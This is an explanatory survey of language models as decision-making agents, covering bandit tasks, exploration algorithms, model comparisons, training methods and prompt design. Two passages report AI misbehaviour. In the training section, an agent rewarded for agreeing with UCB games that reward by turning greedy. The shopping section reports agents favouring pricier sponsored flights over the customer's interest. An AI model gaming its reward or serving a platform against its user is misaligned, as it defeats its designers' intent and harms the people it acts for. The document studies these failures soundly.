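# Language models as decision-making agents: how model choice, prompting, introspection and chain-of-thought reasoning shape what they choose

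## What does it mean to let a language model make decisions?

A large language model is a program that predicts, one word or word fragment at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Most people use such models as chatbots, where the work ends once the answer is on the screen. A model becomes a *decision-making agent* when a second program gives it a goal, shows it what has happened so far, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and then repeats the process, so that the results of each action shape the next prompt. Assistants for shopping, flight operations, medicine and trading can work this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes all such agents as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code that writes the prompts, reads the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the current state.

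That equation complicates the question of whether language models make good decisions, because a model never acts alone. The same model in two harnesses makes two agents, which may behave quite differently. The question therefore has to be about the whole set-up, including the model, its instructions, the form in which it receives its history, and how long it reasons.

### The loop

One of the plainest harnesses comes from Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, who put language models in front of imaginary buttons. The instructions describe a room with five coloured buttons. Each button pays 1 or 0, with a probability that is fixed but unknown, and the goal is the largest total reward over a stated number of presses. Then the loop runs:

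1. The harness writes a prompt with the instructions, the past presses and their payouts, and the question of which button to press next.
2. The model writes a text that ends with a colour between two marker tags.
3. The harness finds the tags and reads off the colour.
4. The harness draws a payout at random, using that button's hidden probability.
5. It adds the press and the payout to the history and goes back to step 1.

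The model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change between rounds, so it can learn about the buttons only from information in the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

Step 3 can go wrong. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make models try more options, notes that conventional algorithms act directly on the list of options, while a model has to express its choice in language and can produce a malformed answer. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, counted an answer as invalid if it was missing, used a letter outside the permitted four, or named a button that was out of service in that round. The screen prevented their human participants from making these mistakes. For a model, the harness needs a rule for handling invalid answers, and that rule becomes part of how the agent behaves.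 The harness can ask again, discard the round, or replace the answer with a permitted action, as Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*.

### The agent as a policy

Decision theorists describe an agent by its *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent has seen to the action it takes. The rule is usually probabilistic. Write $h_t$ for the history before round $t$, that is, all earlier actions and rewards, and $g$ for the instructions. The policy of a language-model agent is then

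$$\pi(a \mid g, h_t) \;=\; \sum_{y\,:\,\text{parse}(y)=a} p_{\theta,\tau}\big(y \mid \phi(g, h_t)\big).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with $\phi$, which turns the instructions and the history into a prompt. The model, with weights $\theta$ and temperature $\tau$, assigns each possible text $y$ a probability of following that prompt. The harness then parses each text into an action. The probability of pressing blue is therefore the total probability of all texts that end in "blue", whatever reasoning they contain.

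The sum covers far too many texts to compute in practice, so people estimate it by running the agent many times. The formula is still useful for seeing where each design choice has its effect.

| Design choice | Where it enters | Examples of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the weights $\theta$ | older or newer, small or large |
| Instructions | $g$ | neutral wording, or a hint that trying every option pays |
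| Form of the history | $\phi$ | a list of every round, or a count and an average for each option |
| Reasoning | the part of $y$ before the action | none, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the action), low or high effort |
| Reflection | text added to the prompt | none, or advice that the model writes after reviewing past attempts |
| Sampling | $\tau$, and the form of answer requested | temperature 0 or 1; one action, or a probability for each |
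| Tools | extra steps before the final action | a calculator, a random-number generator, a search engine |

One complete set of these choices is a *configuration*, and even a few choices produce many configurations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five things about the prompt, each with two settings, which gives $2^5 = 32$ prompts. They ran the half that asked for a single button at two temperatures and the other half at one, which gives 48 configurations per model. A claim such as "this model cannot explore" nearly always applies only to the few configurations that researchers tested.

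Temperature needs a little more explanation, because it is the one setting whose whole purpose is randomness. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token (a word or word fragment), and the program that runs it picks token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose that at $\tau = 1$ "blue" has probability 0.9 and "green" 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of blue rises to about 0.99, and at $\tau = 1.5$ it falls to about 0.81. At $\tau = 0$ the program always takes the top-scoring token. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a temperature of 0 to see what deliberate exploration the model does, without added randomness. A temperature of 1 adds randomness but may not change the action. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.999, the agent will almost always press blue at ordinary temperatures. When the model reasons first,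 the random draws also affect the reasoning, so two runs from the same history can arrive at different buttons by different arguments.

Klissarov and colleagues distinguish between using a language model directly, where its text is itself the action, and indirectly, where it scores situations and a conventional learning algorithm finds actions that score well. In indirect use, the policy is in the algorithm rather than the language model. Most of the agents discussed here use the model directly.

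### Markov decision processes and bandits

A *sequential decision task* is any problem in which an agent acts repeatedly, and each action can affect what the agent meets or knows later on. The standard mathematical form is the *Markov decision process*. As Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set it out, it has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P$ for how states change, and a reward function $r$. At time $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The next state is then a random draw from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, so it depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent's aim is a high expected total, often one that gives distant rewards less weight. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1,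 the total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

In such a process, an agent that sees the whole state can ignore the past, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the present state. Real agents seldom see the whole state. A coding agent, for example, sees a few files and an error message. When part of the state is hidden, the history contains information that the present observation lacks, so the harness feeds it back to the agent.

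A *bandit task* is a decision problem with a single state. The agent picks one of $K$ options with unknown average rewards in each of $T$ rounds, and it learns only the reward of the option it picked. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) Each choice changes what the agent knows but not the options themselves. In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees some information before each choice, and the best option depends on it. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news website that has a visitor's location before it picks a headline. No single headline is best for every visitor, so the agent has to learn a rule that maps visitors to headlines.

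Both kinds of task set *exploration*, trying options in order to learn about them, against *exploitation*, taking the option that looks best so far. An agent that always presses blue will never find out that green was better. An agent that keeps trying everything finds out and then makes no use of it. The usual score for how well an agent handles this is *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best option:

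$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the true average reward of option $a$ and $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages. The formula uses true averages and not actual payouts, so a lucky press of a bad button still counts as a loss.

### Three reference algorithms

To judge whether an agent's regret is large, researchers run simple algorithms on the same task.

*Greedy choice* tries each option once, then always takes the one with the best average so far. Suppose two buttons yield 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better button yields 0 on its first press and the worse one yields 1. The better button's average is then 0, while the worse one's stays above 0 because it includes that first 1, so greedy choice never presses the better button again. Over 100 rounds, it presses the worse button 99 times and loses an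 average of 0.2 per press, for an expected regret of 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, compared with 10 for tossing a coin in every round.

In the opposite case, which has probability 0.36, the better button yields 1 and the worse one 0, and greedy choice loses 0.2 over the whole run. Its results therefore tend to be very good or very bad, so an average over a few runs is a poor measure of its performance. The risk of getting stuck on the worse button is also higher than 0.16. If both first presses yield 0 (probability 0.24) and the algorithm breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on whichever button yields 1 first, which is the worse one 40% of the time. This raises the total risk above a quarter. Trying each option $n$ times at the start reduces the risk, but slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a result showing that the probability of failure shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

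The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, UCB for short, adds a bonus for ignorance. After one try of each option, it picks in every round the option with the largest value of

$$\bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the option's average so far, $n_t(a)$ is how often the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the number of the current round. An option can score high because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly looked at it. The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from the true mean. For a given number of tries, the chance that the true mean lies above the whole expression is at most $t^{-4}$.

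With the same unlucky start, UCB also presses the worse button in round 3, because the better button scores 0 + 1.48 and the worse one 1 + 1.48. But the worse button's bonus shrinks with each press, while the better button's bonus grows because $t$ rises and its press count stays the same. Even if the worse button gives a reward of 1 every time, by round 7 its score has fallen to 1.88 and the better button's has risen to 1.97, so UCB goes back to the better button in round 7 at the latest. It will go back however long the bad luck lasts, because $\ln t$ grows without limit and the worse button's average cannot exceed 1.

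The same formula limits how often UCB can press a bad button. As long as the true averages stay within their confidence bounds, UCB presses a button whose average is $\Delta$ below the best at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds. For a gap of 0.2 and 100 rounds, the limit is 921 presses, which is more than the number of rounds and so has no effect. The limit becomes useful only over thousands of rounds. For short experiments, people often shrink the bonus, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used $\sqrt{1/n}$.

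*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores through random draws. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains it for payouts of 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate. This is a beta distribution whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1, which makes every rate equally likely. A payout of 1 adds one to the chosen option's $\alpha$, and a payout of 0 adds one to its $\beta$. In each round, the algorithm draws a success rate for each option from its distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. The chance of picking an option therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best.

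After the unlucky start, the better button has a beta(1, 2) distribution and the worse one has a beta(2, 1) distribution. The better button gets the higher draw with probability 1/6, so the agent could press it on the next turn. If the agent keeps pressing the worse button and its estimate for that button settles near 0.4, the probability rises to about 0.36.

Russo and colleagues illustrate the advantage of Thompson sampling with an agent that has tried one option 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400, and a third five times with two. A greedy agent would keep choosing the first option more or less forever. The common fix is to pick at random in a fixed share of rounds, but those random picks try the second option as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities of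 about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Raising a language model's temperature looks more like picking at random, because it adds variety without directing it toward the options the agent knows least about, unless the model's own probabilities happen to reflect that uncertainty.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found large differences between the algorithms when they simulated each one 1,000 times on a five-button version of the task above, with a reward probability of 0.6 for one button and 0.4 for the other four. In 48% of its runs, greedy choice never pressed the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds, which is called a suffix failure. The rate was 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. On an easier version, with four buttons and a gap of 0.5 between the best button and the rest, greedy choice still had suffix failures in 19% of runs, but its median reward was the highest of the three. An agent can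 therefore score very well on a short, easy test with little or no exploration.

Whether an agent is too greedy depends on the task. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports that greedy choice performs well when there are very many options. Many of them are then nearly as good as the best, and an agent that drops each disappointing option for the next one also explores as a result. Its regret per round shrinks towards zero in that setting, though not at the best possible rate.

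### Why researchers use buttons

Researchers test language models on bandit tasks, where the model presses imaginary buttons, mainly because the experimenter knows the right answer. The experimenter sets each button's average reward in advance, so regret can be calculated exactly, and UCB and Thompson sampling show what a competent agent would achieve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues list three abilities a decision-maker needs: generalisation from past data, exploration, and planning for distant consequences. A bandit task needs almost no planning, so a failure there points more clearly to poor exploration.

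Guiomar and colleagues take this separation further. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without reward, and then names the biased one. Because sampling earns nothing, the researchers can keep a player's evidence and have a perfect reasoner give the final answer instead. The resulting improvement measures how much the player lost by reasoning badly, and the remaining gap to perfect play measures how much it lost by gathering poor evidence. Perfect play wins only 67.8% of games, since many games are short and the colours are random. The human participants won about 61%, which would look mediocre without that reference point.

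Using a simple task also keeps costs down. Each round is a separate call to the model, and each configuration needs many repeats because payouts are random. Twenty repeats of 100 rounds take 2,000 calls for one configuration on one task. Few groups could afford to compare dozens of configurations if a realistic task replaced the buttons.

Button tasks leave out several features of harder decisions. A bad press wastes one round and does no later harm, so we can learn little from these tasks about long plans, in which an early mistake can ruin the next fifty steps. The tasks also have no real tools that fail or return something unexpected, and no other agents that adapt to what this one does. The history is unusually easy to summarise, since five counts and five averages hold all that matters in a five-button record. In a contextual bandit with many contexts, the agent may meet each combination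 of context and button only a few times, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages then summarise very little. They warn that a fix that works on buttons may not carry over to harder tasks, but they expect failures on buttons to recur there.

The warning seems right. The expectation is less certain, because the button task also removes useful prior knowledge. A button's colour gives no information about its reward. A model that picks a drug, a headline or a line of code was trained on a lot of text about such things, so it may need to explore less.

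## How does the choice of model change the decisions?

Language models differ in release date, size, developer, and whether they were trained to make sequential decisions. Few experiments vary one of these and hold the others fixed. For example, replacing OpenAI's GPT with Anthropic's Claude changes the developer, and usually the size and release date too. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing successive releases of one product line, or *family*, and from comparing a model that researchers have trained further with the version they started from.

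### Five models against 360 people

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three standard psychological tests to 360 people (120 per test) and to five models: GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek. People and models read the same instructions. Newer releases have since overtaken all five models.

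The *Iowa Gambling Task* is a bandit task with four decks of cards and, in this version, 80 rounds. Decks A and B give large rewards, but occasional heavy penalties make them worse in the long run than decks C and D, which give smaller rewards and mild penalties. All five models chose C and D significantly more often than the people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to UCB. In the last ten rounds, the people divided their choices about evenly between C and D, which are worth the same. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini leaned towards D, where penalties are rare, while the other two models leaned towards C, where they are more frequent.

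In the *Cambridge Gambling Task*, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, guesses the colour of the box that hides a coin, and stakes 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of the current score on the guess. The models nearly always picked the majority colour, even when the split was only six to four, while people were less consistent. The models differed more in how much they bet. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the split and got the highest scores. Claude stayed above 60%, GPT-4o generally below 50%, and Gemini mostly below 30%, so Gemini scored lower than the people. The people staked about 25% at six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved.

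Li and colleagues measure optimality here by expected score, which is highest when the player bets as much as allowed on the majority colour. If that colour wins with probability $p$, staking a fraction $f$ multiplies the score by $1 + f(2p-1)$ on average. For $p = 0.6$ and $f = 0.95$ the factor is 1.19, but the player has a 40% chance of losing 95% of their score. A player could instead maximise the average *logarithm* of the score, which determines how fast it grows over many repeated bets, by staking $f = 2p - 1$, or 20% when $p = 0.6$ and 80% when $p = 0.9$. The human players' bets look more like this second rule. Whether the models' steady betting is a strength therefore depends on whether the user wants the highest average score or wants to avoid losing nearly everything.

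The *Wisconsin Card Sorting Task* tests how well a player adapts when a rule changes. The player matches items to cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match is correct. The rule changes without warning after eight correct answers in a row, and the player has to notice. Over 64 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the human players, and the other four models did better. Those four mostly erred by sticking to the old rule after a change, while the human players' errors were more often random.

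Knowing which company made a model does little to predict these differences. On both gambling tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini behaved more like DeepSeek-R1 than like GPT-4o, which is also from OpenAI. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were the two *reasoning models* in the group, meaning models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. That training may explain the similarity, but two models are too few to be sure.

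Some of the models' advantage over people may come from having a written record. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their outcomes, whereas the people saw a page after each round with that round's score and a running total.

### Early commitment

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports results much less favorable to the models. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose between two planets, X and Y, in search of gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition and could answer with only a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

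In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. People in an earlier experiment had split their choices almost evenly. With randomness turned off, the models chose one planet at least four-fifths of the time in between 90 and 97% of runs. They nearly always began with X, and switched only 3 to 9% of the time after a visit without a reward. Switching so rarely did not reduce their rewards, since both planets were equally good.

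In the other condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. With randomness turned off, GPT-4.1 averaged 73 rewards and Gemini 74, while always choosing X would average 75. These are excellent results, but this is another short, easy test that needs little exploration, and the models tried the better planet first. A version in which Y was the better planet would have been a harder test of rigidity.

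To describe the strategy behind the choices, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model. It gives each planet a value $V$, starting at zero, and updates the value of the planet just visited:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + A\,\big(r_t - V_t(a)\big).$$

The learning rate $A$ sets how far one result moves the value. A second number, $\beta$, sets how strictly the agent follows the values:

$$P(\text{choose } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_t(Y) - V_t(X))}}.$$

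At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at very high $\beta$ it always chooses the planet with the higher value. In nearly every condition, the fitted $\beta$ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed. The average learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. At a rate of 0.15, an unrewarded visit lowers a value of 0.25 only to about 0.21, so a bad result does little to change the next choice.

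Wang and colleagues read this as near-deterministic choice, but a $\beta$ of 5 still leaves room for randomness. If one planet has a value of 0.25 and the other 0, it gives the first a 78% chance of being chosen, and the language models stayed with the same planet far more often than that. Either the true $\beta$ is well above 5, or the language models tend to repeat their last choice, a tendency the learning model leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest adding it in future work.

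Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the Iowa task and report a *higher* learning rate for language models than for people. The contradiction is mostly a difference in terminology. A high rate in their model means the agent relies more on its accumulated past results, which is roughly what a low rate means in the formula above. Both fits describe an agent that relies on its whole record and then almost always takes the option it rates highest, which is close to greedy choice.

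### Temperature and top-p

Wang and colleagues repeated everything under four combinations of two sampling settings, temperature and *top-p*. Top-p cuts off unlikely tokens. The program that runs the model ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws the next token from that set. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two, rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33, while a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first.

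| Temperature | Top-p | Effect on a one-token choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | always the likelier letter |
| 1 | 0.5 | the likelier letter whenever it has at least half the probability, so almost always |
| 1 | 1 | a draw from the model's own probabilities |
| 2 | 1 | a draw from flattened probabilities |

The first two rows describe practically the same agent, so the evidence on randomness comes from the last two. Even at temperature 2, with equal planets, DeepSeek stayed with its choice after about 85% of unrewarded visits. Gemini's behavior changed a great deal at that temperature. With unequal planets, it switched after 51% of unrewarded visits but also after 32% of rewarded ones, and its average fell from 74 rewards to 50. Invalid answers, about 2% of the total, explain only a small part of the loss. Most of it came from visits to the worse planet, which took up about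 a third of the rounds.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these sampling settings change how the agent's behaviour looks but not its strategy. Gemini is an exception in their own fit, where its $\beta$ drops to 0.93 at temperature 2. Even so, the added switches had little to do with what the agent still needed to find out. Li and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's decision patterns in all three tests were much the same at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. A designer who wants an agent to explore more should therefore change something other than the sampling settings.

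### Newer releases

Shopping tests show fairly directly what a new release changes, because they can be designed to have an obvious right answer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a mock online shop that displayed eight products. In some trials the listings were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o failed 25% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 failed in about 9% of trials where one price was slightly lower. Errors fell with newer releases and with larger discounts.

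Across model families, though, newer models don't always make better choices. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so 29% of the time.

Newer models also did not converge on the same preferences. Allouah and colleagues randomised products' positions, prices, ratings and labels and estimated how each affected the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. Upgrading Gemini 2.5 Flash from the preview to the official release reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted a substantial share of purchases between products. An upgrade can thus remove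 one kind of error while changing other biases that nobody was monitoring.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of model generations so far. It tests how well 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 explore with a limited computing budget. The model plays a researcher with an open-ended problem, such as choosing good training data for a small language model. It describes an experiment in words, a second AI agent (the same one for every model) writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

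A model's efficiency score depends on how much computing it needs. If the best expert reached a given result after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so on average it needed about 17 hours for what took the best expert 40. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The quality of the final result improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the newest models are mainly reaching good results sooner.

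Jaffe and Sherburn's transcripts suggest that newer models still commit early, but less strongly than older ones. Older models such as o1 often took their first workable solution and just adjusted its settings. After 30 of the 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still found an improvement, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance. The strongest human runs measured this variation at the start and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. The equivalent mistake on a bandit task is trusting an option's average after one or two tries.

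TasteVal tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark assigns every model its problem, so it does not test how well models choose between projects. That skill is harder to grade because experts disagree. To test it, Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of research proposals with preferred answers from experienced researchers, and it estimates that other human researchers agree with those answers only 77% of the time.

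### Shopping agents in 2026

Models still differ widely in recent shopping tests. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) reports that AI agents failed nearly half the time when the payments company Visa had them carry out tasks such as buying a television. Agents using Gemini and Muse scored highest. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake bargain in 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. A ranking from one of these tests may not hold for the other, since completing a purchase and recognising a scam are different skills.

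Models also differ in how they handle conflicts of interest. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington had 23 models book flights in a setting where the platform's interests conflicted with the customer's. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), 15 of the 23 favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in more than half of cases. Allouah and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with models less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored". But the label in their shop was only a mark on the page, and the agent had no platform interest to serve, so a model could avoid sponsored products there and still favour sponsored flights.

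The rest of the configuration can matter as much as the model. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University gave eight models another exploration problem, a simulated shop where looking up product details had an artificial cost. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports that the agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they faced that cost and had only a vague instruction.

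### Size, and training for decisions

The effect of a model's size is easiest to study by comparing versions from the same family. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice without stepping into a hole. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and an invalid answer loses half a point. The version with 3 billion weights averaged about −0.2, and the version with 72 billion averaged 0.38. Only invalid answers can make the average negative, so part of the larger model's advantage came from replying in the required form.

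Training on the task itself helped more. The trained 3-billion model averaged 0.57, about 1.5 times the average of the model 24 times its size. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two main methods for such training on five-option bandit tasks, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

*Imitation* copies a good algorithm:

1. Run UCB on many randomly generated bandit tasks and save 32,000 situations with the option it chose.
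2. For each situation, write out the calculation of every option's score and the resulting choice.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that text when it sees that situation.

*Reinforcement learning* lets the model write its own reasoning:

1. Have the model play 64 random bandit tasks for 50 rounds each.
2. Give each choice a reward.
3. Adjust the weights so that texts which led to better results than expected become more likely, and the others less likely.
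4. Repeat with new tasks.

The payout itself is a noisy reward, because a bad option sometimes pays well. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two replacements. One uses the options' true averages, which the experimenter knows, and runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{\mu(a_t) - \mu_{\min}}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}}.$$

The other gives 1 if the model chose what UCB would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model over 300 rounds, six times the length of its training runs.

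| Agent | Share of choices that were the best option | Suffix failures by round 150 (of 64 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63% | 0 |
| Imitation of UCB | 81% | 4 |
| Reinforcement, payouts | 80% | 3 |
| Reinforcement, true averages | 81% | 4 |
| Reinforcement, agreement with UCB | 86% | 6 |
| UCB | 81% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 79% | 0 |
| Greedy choice | 72% | 16 |

On average the trained agents match the standard algorithms, and the one that earned rewards for agreeing with UCB beats its teacher. It is also the trained agent that most often abandons the best option early. The difference from UCB is only three runs, which alone would prove little. But its written reasoning contains a likely cause. In 98% of cases it referred to a formula of its own, with $C = 0.5$ in the original:

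$$\bar\mu_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_t(a)+1)}{n_t(a)}}.$$

This formula lacks the $\ln t$ term that makes UCB return to neglected options. An option that gave no reward on its single try scores 0.99 under UCB at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300. Under the agent's formula, its score stays at 0.42 no matter how many rounds pass. Chen and colleagues explain the change by noting that, late in a run, UCB nearly always takes the option with the best average, so a model can collect most of the reward for agreeing with UCB by being greedy.

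A model trained by imitation on payouts of only 0 and 1 made arithmetic mistakes with negative payouts, and then often did not use its own calculations. Size mattered again, as the 3-billion model learned from UCB by either route but made no progress from task rewards alone.

Longer tasks make it harder to know which step deserves the credit. The method of Dilkes and colleagues, MS-GRPO, plays a group of games from the same starting position and adds up the reward $C_j$ of each game. It then gives every step of game $j$ the same score, the game's total compared with the group:

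$$A_j = \frac{C_j - \text{mean}(C)}{\text{std}(C)}.$$

If one game in four succeeds with a total of 1 and the others get 0, every step of the successful game scores 1.73 and every step of the others scores −0.58. Bad moves in a successful game therefore get the same credit as good ones. The researchers suspect this contributed to very uneven results on their second game, Snake, where a snake collects apples and has to avoid collisions. Eight training runs averaged −1.49, but the best reached 0.45.

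Narrow training can also make an agent less responsive to changed instructions, so people who deploy one can't count on new instructions to change its behaviour. When told that the apples were poisoned and cost a point each, the best Snake agent did considerably worse than the untrained model, apparently because it kept going after them.

Both training studies used small models from 2024. The progress in TasteVal may have a different cause, since Jaffe and Sherburn think laboratories may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments.

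### Cost and speed

A cheaper model is sometimes better value than one that makes better decisions. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter, reports that Claude Opus 5 matched the stronger Claude Fable 5 on many tasks at half the running cost. Whether such a saving is worthwhile depends on how much mistakes cost. If the more expensive model adds 10 cents to each purchase and lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points, it pays for itself if the average error costs more than $2. It is therefore probably worth using to book a flight but not to choose a mousepad.

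Making an older model think longer can also cost more than using a newer one. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes no gain, and its total cost rose by 53%. It roughly matched Opus 5.5 but cost 42% more. Both models cost far less than human experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. The harness also affects cost. A small change in how it reused earlier prompts cut the cost of the researcher model about fivefold without affecting the results.

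Where speed matters, small models with short answers have an advantage. The trained Frozen Lake agent was limited to 200 tokens per move, while the 72-billion-parameter model it beat was allowed 4,096. For a narrow task that never changes, a language model may be the wrong choice. Dilkes and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network on Snake, and it averaged 4.58, compared with 0.45 for their best language model. On a slippery version of Frozen Lake, which neither had trained on, the language model did better, scoring 0.32 to the network's 0.17.

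## How much does the wording of the prompt change the decisions?

Rewriting a prompt takes almost no effort, so it is usually the first thing people try when an agent chooses badly. Some rewrites tell the model how to decide, some restate the goal, and some change details that seem irrelevant, such as the names of the options. Experiments have found large effects from all three kinds, though a rewrite that improves one model's decisions can make another's worse.

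### Thirty-two prompts

The 2024 experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is still the standard reference, although its models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) are now history. They built their 32 prompts from five two-way choices:

- The options are coloured buttons, or advertisements on a website.
- The instructions are neutral, or they hint at exploration. With buttons, the hint tells the model that it is "a bandit algorithm". With advertisements, it explains that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation.
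- The history is a list of every round, or a count and an average for each option.
- The model names one option, or gives a probability for each, and the harness draws from those probabilities.
- The model answers at once, or it first reasons step by step.

The main test was the harder of the two button tasks described earlier, with five buttons, a gap of 0.2 and 100 rounds. An agent can fail at this in two ways. One is the suffix failure already described. For run $R$ out of $N$ runs of $T$ rounds, let $\text{SuffFail}(t,R)$ be 1 if the agent never presses the best button from round $t$ to the end, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the average

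$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \text{SuffFail}(t,R),$$

which Krishnamurthy and colleagues report for the second half of the run, $t = T/2$.

In a *uniform-like failure* the agent keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settles on the good one. If $f_a(t,R)$ is the share of the first $t$ rounds in which the agent pressed button $a$, the measure is the share of the least-pressed button, averaged over runs:

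$$\text{MinFrac}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N} \min_a f_a(t,R).$$

This measure, multiplied by the number of buttons $K$, runs from 0, when the agent ignores at least one button in every run, to 1, when it presses all of them equally. There is no fixed pass mark, but an agent fails if its value stays well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling and does not fall over the rounds.

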